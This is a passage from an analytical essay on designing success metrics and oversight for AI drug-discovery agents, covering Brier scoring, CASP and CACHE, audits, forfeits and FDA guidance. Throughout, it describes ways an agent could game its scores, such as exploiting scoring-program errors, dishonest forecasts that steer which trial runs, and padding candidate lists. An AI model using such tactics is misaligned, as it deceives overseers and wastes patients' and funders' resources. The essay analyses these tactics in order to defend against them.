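Total health gained also depends on decisions that a discovery agent doesn't make. Suppose a drug could give 100,000 people 0.2 QALYs a year each. It produces 20,000 QALYs a year if everyone gets it and 6,000 if the price excludes 70% of them, although the agent's work is the same. Price can also decide whether patients get a drug at all. NICE considered two brands of interferon beta, Extavia and Betaferon, to be the same drug, but it recommended Extavia and rejected Betaferon, the most expensive of the drugs under review.

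It is therefore fairer to judge the agent on the gain per treated patient and the number of patients who could benefit, and to judge the company on how many of those patients it reaches. The agent still has some influence on access, since it may be able to choose between a pill and an infusion, or between a molecule that needs refrigeration and one that doesn't. Its score could include the cost of making and delivering the drug, but not the company's profit margin.

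## Forecasts and blind experiments that can be scored within months

A funder can delay payment until it knows how much a drug has helped patients, but an agent needs feedback while it is still working. Some quick measures resist gaming fairly well because they reward the agent for correctly predicting the results of experiments, whatever those results are. Unlike a hit rate, which credits only designs that work, a forecast score gives equal credit for correctly predicting a failure or a success, so the agent gains nothing by overrating a weak drug.

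### Scoring a forecast with the Brier rule

Before each experiment, the agent states the probability $q$ that the experiment will succeed. The result $o$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the agent's penalty is $(q-o)^2$. The Brier score is the average penalty over many forecasts, so lower is better.

Suppose the true chance of success is 70%. An agent that says 70% has an average penalty of

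$$0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21,$$

while one that says 90% has an average penalty of

$$0.7 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.25.$$

In general, if the true chance is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first part depends only on how uncertain the experiment's outcome is. The second part is zero only if the agent reports the true chance, so the agent scores best on average by reporting honestly. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

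A good raw score doesn't prove skill, however. If 30% of experiments in some field succeed, a program that always answers 30% will also score 0.21, without reading anything about them. An agent can do even better by forecasting only experiments that are almost certain to work. If the true chance of success is 95%, an honest forecast scores 0.0475 on average but provides no useful information. Someone other than the agent should therefore choose the questions, and the agent's score should be compared with a simple baseline's score on the same questions.

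Suppose an agent can sort the experiments in that field into two equal groups, one with a 10% chance of success and one with 50%. Its average penalty is 0.17, which beats the baseline by 0.04. About 130 forecasts would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. An agent that forecasts its own assays could make that many in weeks, but a company that runs three trials a year would need more than 40 years.

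Real margins can be even smaller. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested language models on general questions from the betting site Polymarket. On questions settled from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models beat the base rate of 0.216 by only 0.024 to 0.033. The models saw only the question, and newer models have since replaced them.

### How well AI models forecast trials

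Thousands of finished trials could serve as test questions, but a model may already have their results. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four language models whether each of 675 phase 3 cancer trials had run to completion. She measured how often a model gave a completed trial a higher probability of completion than a stopped one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.923, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

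The questions contained part of the answer because they included each trial's enrollment number. When a trial ends, the public registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who enrolled, and the median was 296 for completed trials and 96 for stopped ones. Removing this number reduced Claude's score only to 0.899, but the models also remembered many of the trials. Claude gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials when given a description without the title or registry number.

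Fezzi therefore collected 136 trials whose final status appeared in the registry after 1 December 2025, when GPT-5.5's training data ended. Claude's score fell to 0.722 and GPT-5.5's to 0.647, and the results for Gemini 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were compatible with guessing. Claude's training data ran until June 2026, so it could have included some of these outcomes. But Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 was smallest on the trials whose outcomes could have been in only Claude's training data, so memorization probably doesn't explain the lead. On 43 trials that ended after both cutoffs, Claude scored 0.824, though only nine of those had stopped.

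This ability is real but modest, and it concerns predicting whether a trial finishes, not whether the drug works. Only 16% of the stopped trials in Fezzi's full dataset cited poor efficacy or futility. When she counted only those trials as stopped, Claude's Brier score improved from 0.101 to 0.089, but it no longer beat a constant forecast, which scored 0.057 because 94% of the remaining trials had been completed.

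Phase 2, where most drugs fail, may also be the hardest phase to forecast. In *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025), a model trained on trial descriptions scored 0.163 on phase 1 trials of neuroscience drugs, 0.238 on phase 2 and 0.155 on phase 3. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time never scores worse than 0.25. A single accuracy figure for all phases can hide this weakness. Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes* notes that the researchers behind one forecasting project did not break down their accuracy by phase.

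The surest way to prevent leakage is to collect forecasts before anyone has published a result. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition of the same name that does this four times a year. Entrants answer questions drawn from trials' registered plans, such as whether patients on the drug will do significantly better than the comparison group on a named outcome. They submit their forecasts before a three-month window opens, and only trials whose first results appear during that window count.

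Confirming that no earlier result exists is hard because results can first appear in a conference abstract or a financial filing. CT Open uses language models to search for such leaks. Researchers checked 50 of the accepted trials by hand, spending two to four hours on each, and found no leaks for 49. Results for the other had appeared in a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn. In initial tests on trials from 2025, simple statistical models were competitive with language models and sometimes beat them. Companies may announce good results sooner than bad ones, so the baseline should come from the same time window as the forecasts.

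### Blind challenges: CASP and CACHE

A blind challenge gives every team the same problem before anyone knows the answer. CASP has done this for protein structures every two years since 1994. Laboratories that are about to solve a structure provide the protein's sequence, and teams submit predicted structures before the real one is public (CASP, 2026). Independent assessors, who may not compete in the categories they judge, compare the predictions with the real structures. CASP released the first proteins of its 2026 round in late April and the results at the end of November. CASP is cheap to run because the laboratories would have solved the structures anyway.

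CASP recorded AlphaFold 2's breakthrough on single proteins in 2020, a large improvement on protein complexes in 2022, and what looked like a plateau in 2024. In that last round, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that predicting the fold of a single protein domain was nearly solved. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the complexes were very difficult, especially antibodies bound to their targets, and that each group got only about a quarter of those right. The organisers responded by making immune complexes a separate category in 2026, which directs effort towards a weakness that matters for drug design.

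*我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and a supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories that year, including immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects among their answers. The rankings only compare teams with each other, so they don't show whether the winning predictions are accurate enough to design a drug.

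AI agents may lack the skill of choosing among answers. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that coding agents with database access predicted structures reasonably well but chose between their own attempts barely better than chance. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) argues that general-purpose models mostly recall published structures, which is another reason to test them on unpublished ones.

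CACHE applies the same idea to finding small molecules that bind to a given protein. Each team picks up to 100 purchasable compounds, and an outside laboratory tests them all. Teams with a promising compound then choose up to 50 close relatives of it. If none of the relatives bind, the first result was probably a fluke. A committee of industry scientists scores the compounds on binding, novelty and suitability for further chemistry. In the fifth challenge, for example, the committee didn't know which team had chosen which compound.

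The table draws on *CACHE Challenge #1* (Li, Ackloo and colleagues), *CACHE Challenge #2* (Steinmann Group, 2025), *CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) and CACHE's own reports on the fourth and fifth challenges.

| Target protein | Compounds tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LRRK2 (Parkinson's disease) | 1,955 | 73 bound in the first test; seven chemical families confirmed, all weak |
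| Nsp13 (coronavirus) | 1,957 | 0.7% bound |
| Nsp3 (coronavirus) | 1,739 | 28 confirmed, 27 of them built on a known motif |
| CBLB (cancer) | 1,688 | Two clearly confirmed, one of them chemically new |
| MCHR1 (metabolic disorders) | 1,455 | 44 went on to the second round; nine of 24 teams succeeded |

These rates are far below the 27% for Claude's protein binders, but finding small molecules that bind is a different problem. CACHE's organisers also chose the targets, which removes the easiest way to inflate a hit rate. The Nsp3 challenge also shows why the committee scores novelty. The organisers asked for new chemical structures, and most submitted compounds were new, but nearly all of those that bound resembled known ones.

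CACHE is much slower than CASP because someone has to make, ship and test the compounds. Conscience's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that most challenges take 18 to 24 months. The MCHR1 challenge began in December 2023 and its results came out in August 2026, according to Conscience's *CACHE Challenge #5 reveals multiple paths to success against a hard-to-target GPCR* (2026). Teams get their first-round data earlier. A company with a working assay and a stock of compounds could probably run a similar test in a few months, provided that people outside the agent's team chose the target and took the measurements.

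### Testing what the agent rejected

A hit rate shows what share of an agent's picks worked, but not how many good candidates the agent missed. If an agent ranks 10,000 compounds and recommends the top 100, a laboratory can estimate how many good ones were missed by also testing a random sample of the other 9,900.

| | Compounds | Tested | Active in the test | Estimated active in the whole group |
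|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's picks | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Rejects | 9,900 | 200 | 4 | 198 |

The agent's picks were ten times as likely to be active as its rejects, so its ranking was useful. But it found only 20 of about 218 active compounds, or 9%. The number it missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 500, because the estimate is based on four active compounds in a sample of 200 rejects. Missing most of the active compounds might not matter to a company that needs one starting point, unless the missed ones bind more tightly or belong to a more promising chemical family.

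The same sample can be used to estimate predictive validity, the correlation between a ranking and later results, at least for assay results. Testing only the top picks gives a poor estimate because their scores are similar, while a random sample covers nearly the whole range. If the correlation in a sample of 200 is 0.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.28 to 0.51. The laboratory could also test a few rejected compounds in animals, but it couldn't ethically give them to patients only to complete the data.

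Conscience, the non-profit that runs CACHE, estimates that a team spends about $50,000 per round on staff, computing, equipment and up to 100 compounds, which is at least $500 per compound. At that price, 200 rejects would cost $100,000. This is a crude guide. It includes the cost of spending two months choosing compounds, which a random sample doesn't require, but it excludes the laboratory tests, which CACHE pays for separately. A cheaper design adds ten random rejects to every batch of 100 picks. After 20 batches, the laboratory has tested 200 rejects for about 10% more money, although the agent may have changed in the meantime.

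CACHE has a cheaper approximation, which uses the other teams' picks in place of an agent's rejects. It gives every team the full list of tested compounds without the results and asks which are active. In the first challenge, CACHE found no significant sign that the teams could tell, and in the fourth there were too few active compounds to judge. In the fifth, one team that scored zero on its own picks scored 48.4 on the shared list, where the best score was 89.9, while another scored 14.8 on its own picks and zero on the list. Scoring teams only on their own picks would have misjudged at least one of the two, though with so few active compounds, luck must have played a large part.

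A laboratory test can miss good compounds too. In the Nsp3 challenge, researchers also soaked crystals of the protein in each of the 1,739 compounds separately to see which would bind. The results led them to retest some compounds that had failed the earlier tests, and three of these bound. If an assay misses active compounds, testing a sample of those the agent rejected will make its judgement look better than it is.

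An agent could game this measure by filling its starting list with absurd molecules, since a random sample of those would contain no misses. Someone else should therefore set the list beforehand, draw the sample after the agent submits its ranking, and hide from the laboratory which compounds the agent picked.

### Credit for stopping and for negative results

Stopping a weak drug before phase 2 saves about $13 million, which is a reason to reward early stops, and AstraZeneca's reform rewarded even teams whose findings ended their own project. But an agent paid for each programme it stops could game the payment, because it can start a programme on paper for a few dollars' worth of computing. If each early stop earned $50,000, the agent could start 100 hopeless programmes, stop them all and collect $5 million.

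Giving the agent a fixed research budget, with no bonus for stopping programmes, is safer. The agent can spend what it saves by stopping one programme on others, but it wastes part of its own budget if it starts a programme only to stop it. A small bonus could still be reasonable for stopping programmes that other people chose.

Why a trial stopped also matters. Companies attributed 28% of the 434 stopped trials in Fezzi's data to trouble recruiting patients and 17% to business or administrative reasons, compared with 16% to poor efficacy or futility and 8% to safety. Stopping a trial that can't find patients saves money, but it reveals little about the drug. Because these explanations are self-reported, a funder should ask for the data behind the decision.

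It is also hard to know whether stopping a programme was a mistake, because nobody sees what the drug would have done. As with rejected compounds, the operator can send one in ten stopped programmes, chosen at random, to the next inexpensive test to estimate how many good drugs the agent is abandoning.

Publishing negative results helps other laboratories avoid the same dead end, and CACHE releases the data on its inactive compounds partly for this reason. But rewarding every negative result would encourage experiments too small to find anything. A study with ten animals per group will miss a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) about 60% of the time. A negative result should therefore earn credit only if the researchers registered the question in advance, someone outside the project wanted the answer, and the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out a useful effect.

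### When the forecaster can change the result

The Brier rule rewards honesty only if the agent can't affect the outcome. Suppose a well-designed trial has a 60% chance of success. An honest forecast then has an expected penalty of 0.24. If the agent also designs the trial, it could enrol so few patients that the chance falls to 5%, forecast 5%, and reduce its expected penalty to 0.0475. It could get the same penalty by choosing a weak comparator that raises the chance to 95% and forecasting 95%. Both designs shrink $p(1-p)$, the part of the expected penalty that depends on the experiment. The agent therefore does best with trials whose results are almost certain in advance, which are the least informative.

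Companies have begun to use the same AI systems to forecast trials and to help design them. *Introducing Delphi*, from the drug developer Formation Bio, describes a system of AI agents that forecasts whether trials will meet their main endpoint. The system stores each forecast in a time-stamped record that nobody can alter, which is good practice. The company also uses it to compare possible designs for trials of its own drugs. Forecasts of other companies' trials are a fair test because Formation Bio doesn't run those trials, but forecasts for its own drugs are harder to judge because only the design it chooses will produce a result.

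That creates another problem, even if the agent chooses between designs that other people wrote. Suppose design A has a 60% chance of success and design B has 10%, and the company runs whichever gets the higher forecast. An honest agent gets A chosen and expects a penalty of 0.24. An agent that forecasts 5% for A and 10% for B gets B chosen and expects a penalty of only 0.09, and nobody discovers the lie because A never runs.

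The theory of decision markets, in which forecasts determine what someone does, offers a solution. The company chooses by lottery, giving each design some chance of running, and divides the penalty by that chance. If the designs run with probabilities $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, and honest or dishonest forecasts for them have expected penalties $c_A$ and $c_B$, the agent's total expected penalty is

$$\pi_A \times \frac{c_A}{\pi_A} + \pi_B \times \frac{c_B}{\pi_B} = c_A + c_B.$$

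The probabilities cancel out, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the choice. If the lottery picks the option with the higher forecast nine times out of ten, the expected penalty is 0.33 (0.24 + 0.09) for honest forecasts and 0.63 for the false one.

Choosing between the designs by lottery means running the apparently worse one a tenth of the time. It also makes the scores noisier, because a penalty from the less likely design is multiplied by ten. These drawbacks may be acceptable for assays and perhaps for some animal studies, but not for a large trial, where the wrong choice could cost many millions of dollars and expose patients to risk for little benefit. The lottery also fails if the agent wrote both designs, because the agent could make both results predictable.

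For trials, it is better if one team or agent writes the protocol and an outside forecaster with no stake in the drug sees it only once it is final. Even an outsider can avoid being scored on difficult trials if its forecasts decide which trials go ahead. If the company runs only trials with a forecast above 30%, the forecaster can say 29% whenever it is unsure, and nobody will score that forecast because the trial won't run.

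A published forecast can also affect a trial that is already running. If a well-known system gives the drug a 10% chance of success, patients may decline to join and investors may withdraw, and the trial may stop for reasons unrelated to the drug. When the forecast's only purpose is to test the forecaster, an independent body should keep it sealed until the trial's results are published.

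## Combining measures and assigning the oversight

Forecast scores and blind tests are available within months, but they cover only experiments. Added-benefit ratings and QALYs measure benefit to patients, but they are not available until years after the agent has done its work. A programme needs both kinds of measure, a rule for combining them, and someone outside the team to check each one.

### Building a scorecard

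1. State the goal as health gained, naming the patients and the best treatment they already have.
2. Choose one slow measure, as close to the goal as the programme can afford to wait for. With several, the team could later emphasise whichever came out best.
3. Choose two or three quick measures that predict the slow one and are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.
4. Set limits on harm that no gain elsewhere can offset.
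5. Before the agent starts, write down every threshold, name who will take each measurement, and set a date for checking whether the quick measures still predict the slow one.

The third step matters because measures that share an error add little to each other. Suppose a quick test correlates with benefit to patients at 0.5. If a second test is equally good and its errors are independent of the first's, the average of the two correlates at 0.63. With three such tests, the average correlates at 0.71. Two docking programs with the same scoring function make mostly the same errors, so averaging them would leave the correlation near 0.5.

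Averaging measures works when their errors are random and partly cancel, but it works badly when an agent is searching for errors, because the agent can find one and exploit it as much as possible.

### Why a weighted sum is easy to game

In this example, each measure shows how many standard deviations a candidate lies above the average one, and all three have equal weight.

| | Binding score | Effect in cells | Safety margin | Average |
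|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound candidate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Candidate that exploits the binding program | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |

The second candidate wins, although it is ordinary on every measure except the one the agent gamed. In a weighted sum, another unit of binding earns the same credit however high the score already is, so the agent does best by raising whichever measure gives the most credit per dollar. If a unit of binding costs $1 in computing and a unit of effect in cells costs $5,000 in experiments, the effect in cells needs 5,000 times the weight to earn the same credit per dollar. Nobody knows these costs in advance, and they change whenever the agent finds a new exploit.

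A minimum threshold on each measure limits the damage. If every candidate has to reach 1 on all three, the sound candidate passes and the other fails. A gamed binding score can still get a molecule past the binding threshold, but it can't make up for a weak effect in cells.

Thresholds also have drawbacks. If a good drug has a 90% chance of passing each of several independent tests, it has a 73% chance of passing three and a 59% chance of passing five, which is a reason to keep the list short. An agent can also resubmit a poor candidate until it passes by luck, so the scorer should count every attempt. And a threshold gives no reason to do better than the minimum, as AstraZeneca found when it counted compounds. If more candidates pass than the programme can test, it should choose among them by the measure that is hardest to game.

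A harm limit should apply to the highest rate of harm consistent with the data, not just to the observed rate. If none of 30 animals has a seizure, the true rate could still be almost 10%. A rule that required only "no significant harm" would reward an agent for proposing small studies.

### The measures compared

The delay is the usual wait for the check's result. In the last column, "low" means days or weeks of someone's work, "medium" means a set of experiments or a long analysis, and "high" means a new trial or years of data collection.

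| Measure | Likeliest way to game it | Required check | Who performs it | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed score | Exploit errors in the program | A second predictor and a physical check, both outside the reward | Staff outside the agent's team | Hours | Low |
| Laboratory hit rate | Pick easy targets or a loose threshold | Fixed targets and thresholds, blind testing | Outside laboratory | Weeks | Medium |
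| Agent's reported result | Choose the most favourable analysis | Recalculation from raw readings | Second analyst | Days | Low |
| Number of candidates | Submit near-copies | Review of the evidence for each one | Panel with no quota | Weeks | Low |
| Months saved | Start the clock late or stop it early | First spending to first patient, for every programme | Funder's auditor | Years | Low |
| Phase 1 pass rate | Advance inert molecules or relabel failures | A full list of trials, with AI's role stated beforehand | Outside analyst | One to two years | Low |
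| Approvals | Make follow-on drugs and test them against placebo | Trial against the best existing treatment | Independent trial group | Years | High |
| Rare-disease status | Divide a common disease | Total patients across all uses | Independent panel | Months | Low |
| Surrogate endpoint | Change the marker and not the disease | Confirmatory trial | Independent trial group | Years | High |
| Added-benefit rating | Use a weak comparator | A comparator that the assessor names | National assessment body | Months after launch | High, with the trial |
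| QALYs gained | Assume that benefits last | A new model from raw trial data | University group | Months | Medium |
| Payment by results | Change the comparison group | A fixed comparison group and review dates | Independent data holder | Two years or more | High |
| Antibiotic subscription | Design a molecule to score points | Results in patients, resistance data | Outside specialists | Yearly | Medium |
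| Forecast score | Pick easy questions or influence results | Questions from outsiders | Body that holds the forecasts | Weeks to years | Low |
| Blind challenge | Copy known binders | Scoring for novelty | Organisers' committee | Months to two years | Medium |
| Sample of rejects | Pad the starting list | A list that someone else sets | Laboratory that doesn't know the agent's picks | Weeks | Medium |

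Many of the cheap checks are also quick, so a programme has little excuse for leaving them out. If the agent's team chooses and pays the checker, the checker has a reason to please the team, so the payment should come from a separate budget.

### Deferred credit

Deferred credit gives part of a reward at an early milestone and the rest when patients' results are known. Suppose a funder offers a company 30 units when a drug passes phase 2 and another 70 if a later trial shows that patients benefit. If that trial fails, the company returns the 30. Without this return rule, a company could gain 30 units by getting a drug it knows is useless through phase 2.

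Honest programmes fail too, so the repayment rule should cover only the reward. A company that also had to repay its research costs would avoid any target that might fail. Delaying payment also weakens the incentive. For a company that needs a 10% annual return, 70 units in eight years are worth 33 today, so the funder would have to promise 150 for the payment to be worth 70 today. A small company may have spent the first payment by the time the trial ends, so the funder can ask for a bank guarantee or leave the money in an account that neither side controls.

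The final payment also depends on someone publishing the result. RAPS's *Study* reports that results were published for 88% of completed trials that regulators had required after approval or companies had promised. The share was 94% for efficacy trials and 75% for safety trials. A contract should therefore treat a missing result as a failure, especially when the trial concerns safety.

Deferred credit and the forfeit affect people more directly than they affect the agent. A model has no money to lose, and it may be retired years before the trial ends. A failed trial changes what a model does only if the operator uses the result to train a later model or to choose between models. Telling the agent about the forfeit only adds another instruction, and the rule against shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* had little effect on most agents. Deferred credit is useful mainly because it gives the operator a reason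 to keep gameable scores out of training, pay for hidden tests and stop weak programmes.

### How large a forfeit has to be

Random audits can catch gaming long before a trial does. Suppose gaming gains the operator 10 units and audits catch 20% of cases. The operator then has an 80% chance of keeping the 10 units and a 20% chance of losing them and paying a forfeit $F$. Gaming stops being worthwhile when $0.2F$ exceeds $0.8 \times 10$, so

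$$F > \frac{10 \times 0.8}{0.2} = 40.$$

If audits caught only 5% of cases, the forfeit would have to exceed 190 units, while at 50% it would have to exceed only 10. The detection rate is the share of projects that auditors examine multiplied by the share of gaming they notice in those projects. An auditor who examines two projects in five and notices half of the gaming in them catches 20%.

A company can't forfeit more than it can pay. If it can pay at most 20 units, it will be deterred only if audits catch more than a third of cases. If audits wrongly convict 2% of honest operators, the forfeit has to exceed 44 units, and honest operators lose almost one unit per project on average. The language model that checked research agents' logs flagged many sound projects, so a person should check any such flag before anyone forfeits anything.

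### Trial registration, and a penalty that rarely arrives

Registration puts a trial's plan, including its main outcome, on public record, so outsiders can see if the company later changes the plan. American law requires most drug trials after phase 1 to be registered on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov and to report results there within a year of completion. In March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to be missing results or had not cleared quality control. FDA (2026) reports that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the rule had no results on the site, but does not state the period the analysis covered.

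Late reporting is even more common. In the early years of the current rule, 41% of 4,209 trials due to report met the one-year deadline. *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* reports that about half of trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health posted results on time between 2019 and 2022.

The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts only 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement shows no fine in any of the eight cases. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to a campaign group's request to publish the preliminary notices but refused its request for fines. Eight formal notices against 3,000 trials is a detection rate of about 0.27%. At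 that rate, the audit formula requires a forfeit of more than 370 times the gain. This is only a rough guide, because the 3,000 trials were outstanding in one month and the notices cover several years.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold think most lapses come from missed deadlines, staff changes and unclear responsibility. Tidmarsh's *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* gives evidence that large companies generally report better than academic medical centres. This fits the lawyers' explanation, since large companies have departments for this work. A forfeit does little to prevent forgotten deadlines, so a programme should also name the person who has to post each result. Publicity may help a little. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis*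 reports an average rise of 2.17% in compliance among 39 sponsors over about three months of campaigning, but it had no comparison group.

Because of the phase 1 exemption, companies mostly didn't have to report results from the trials behind the claim that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs pass phase 1. A funder can close this gap for its own programmes by requiring that every trial in people be registered and its results reported.

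### Committees that can stop a trial

Many large trials have an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who see the results by treatment group while the trial is running. The company and the trial's doctors don't see these results. The committee can recommend stopping the trial if the drug does harm, if it clearly works, or if the trial is unlikely to give an answer. Both the heart-drug trial and the torcetrapib trial ended early after such committees recommended it.

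A laboratory could use the same arrangement for an agent. Two or three outsiders would compare the hidden test results with the scores the agent sees, and pause the programme if the two diverged. They would need the authority to pause it in writing, because an agent's operators will be reluctant to stop while the visible score is rising. But a monitoring committee usually accepts the trial's endpoint as given, so someone else still has to ask whether that endpoint matters to patients.

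### The FDA's draft guidance on AI evidence

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps for judging whether to trust a model's output. The company states the question, defines the model's role in answering it, and assesses the risk of a wrong answer. It then plans tests of the model, runs them, records the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

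The third step assesses risk, which determines how much checking the remaining steps require. Risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a mistake would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial patients can go home after a dose. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full vials are, but staff also measure a sample from each batch. A mistake would still be serious, but the second check reduces the model's influence and lowers the risk to medium. The same reasoning suggests that an independent test can be an alternative to proving that an agent is nearly perfect.

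The guidance is only a draft, doesn't bind anyone, and excludes drug discovery. It would apply to an AI analysis that supports an application for approval, but not to an agent choosing molecules. Principles that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency agreed in January 2026 are usefully broader in that they call for risk-based assessment of complete systems (Ropes & Gray, *Black boxes, white coats and red tape*, 2026). For a research agent, the system would include its tools, prompts and the people who choose among its outputs.

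The FDA's leadership has since changed. Makary left in May 2026 after 13 months, and Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner, according to Axios' *Marty Makary out as FDA chief* (2026). The agency's chief AI officer also left. Tala Fakhouri, who helped write the draft before leaving the FDA, told PharmaVoice in July that the agency's policy on companies' use of AI had not changed and that she didn't expect it to. The drug centre's page, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still describes the guidance as a draft. In November, FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework for "super intelligence" a key priority. An executive order now requires that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

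The FDA also has to choose success metrics for its own work with AI. It has proposed a pilot to test whether AI improves early-phase trials. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics asked the agency for specific metrics and goals.

In August 2026, Wendy Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a developer of biological drugs, proposed a stricter test in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*. They want regulators to test any model that supports an approval against real patients' outcomes, not just against other models. They also want reviewers to be able to see the model's training data, assumptions and known failures.

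This test is feasible for the model that sends patients home. The company could keep everyone in hospital at first and record the model's predictions. If none of 300 patients it labels low-risk has the reaction, the true rate in that group is probably below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such patients. The test is much harder for a model that predicts which targets matter in Alzheimer's disease, because relevant trials are few and the next results may arrive after a newer model has replaced it. In that case a good record on past trials can't replace a new trial, and Epstein and Niazi agree that only a real trial would be enough.

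### A worked programme for a laboratory

Suppose a university laboratory has five years and $5 million to look for a drug for dry macular degeneration, using an agent like Robin. The laboratory wants patients to keep useful sight longer than they do with the best existing treatment.

The laboratory chooses reading speed after two years in a randomised trial as its slow measure. It rejects growth of the damaged area of the retina, which scans can show within a year, because two drugs that the FDA approved in 2023 slow this growth but did not clearly preserve sight in their main trials. The laboratory can't afford the two-year trial, so a company that licenses its drug would run it, and most of the laboratory's reward would depend on the result.

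| Part of the scorecard | Measure | Requirement | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow measure | Loss of reading speed over two years | Less than with the best existing treatment, with a 95% interval that excludes zero | Independent trial group |
| Quick measure | Clearance of natural photoreceptor fragments by cells from six donors | At least 1.5 times the untreated level in four donors | Second laboratory, with coded samples |
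| Quick measure | Loss of retinal function in animals | At least 20% slower than without the drug | Contract laboratory |
| Quick measure | Forecasts of experiments that outsiders choose | Better than the base rate over 130 forecasts | Statistician outside the team |
| Harm limit | Death of retinal cells at ten times the intended dose | Below 5%, even at the top of the interval | Second laboratory |
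| Harm limit | Serious eye damage in animals | None in 60 animals | Contract laboratory |

The forecasts test the agent, and the other measures test its molecules. If the agent forecasts badly, the laboratory should replace it or ignore its rankings, but a molecule that has passed every test can still advance. Even the last limit is modest, because if none of 60 animals shows damage, the true rate of damage could still be about 5%.

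The agent works with a cheap assay that uses fluorescent beads, and it now proposes three compounds.

| Compound | Clearance of beads | Clearance of natural fragments | Cells killed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0-fold | 1.0-fold | 1% | Reject, because the compound itself glows |
| B | 4.0-fold | 3.1-fold | 12% | Reject, because it exceeds the harm limit |
| C | 2.2-fold | 1.9-fold | 2% | Test in animals |

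Adding the two clearance figures would rank A first and C last, yet C is the only one that passes. The scorecard shows that C is worth an animal study, which is all the laboratory has to decide at this point, but it doesn't show that C will preserve sight.

If C passes in animals, the team receives 20 units of credit, perhaps as a follow-on grant. It receives another 80 if the trial succeeds, but loses any unspent part of the first grant if the trial fails. The laboratory reserves $750,000 for checks and puts someone outside the team in charge of that money. That person has a randomly chosen one in five analyses redone and adds ten rejected compounds to every batch of 100 for testing. After two years, the laboratory compares the donor-cell results with the animal results. If the two no longer agree for the agent's best compounds, the laboratory stops using the cell test to choose among those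 compounds.

### What a funder or a government would change

A funder supports many programmes, so it can apply the slow measure to all of them together. If 20 programmes each have a 5% chance of producing a useful drug, there is a 36% chance that none will, even if every team does excellent work. Punishing each failure would encourage teams to choose safe targets. The funder should judge single programmes mainly by their quick measures and their honesty in reporting, and wait for patients' results before judging the whole portfolio. It should also give every team the same hidden tests, pay the testing laboratories directly, and require results from every arm, including abandoned ones.

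A government has to consider who gets the drug and what else the money could buy. Its slow measure should be QALYs gained, minus those that the same spending would have produced elsewhere, with a separate count of the patients who did not get the drug. Unlike a laboratory, a government can extend the reporting law to phase 1, require companies to state AI's role before the first human dose, have a public statistics office hold the outcome data, and fine companies that break the rules. The ClinicalTrials.gov record suggests that more frequent penalties would be more effective than higher maximum fines. If the government sets its regulators a target for speed, it should have someone else count the safety problems that appear later.

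### When checking costs more than it saves

Every check takes time, and patients may die while waiting for a drug that works. Guidance can add to the delay even when its writers meant it to be flexible. Fakhouri told the health reporter Brittany Trang that companies were interpreting the FDA's draft as conservatively as possible to avoid risk. RAPS reports that the industry group PhRMA asked the agency not to apply one approach to every kind of model.

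The harm from a delay depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose a candidate has a 5% chance of becoming a drug that would produce 1,000 QALYs a year. Repeating its key experiment in a second laboratory delays it by a month, which loses about 4 QALYs in expectation. If one in ten such checks prevents a pointless $13 million phase 2 trial, each check saves $1.3 million on average, equivalent to 26 QALYs at $50,000 each. The check is well worth making unless it is expensive or often rejects good drugs.

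Now suppose a drug has finished phase 3 and has a 90% chance of working. The delay from a second, two-year trial would lose an expected 1,800 QALYs. The trial would be justified only if the drug did more than 18,000 QALYs of harm in the one case in ten where it doesn't work. For most drugs, approval with close monitoring would be better, if someone can withdraw the drug quickly.

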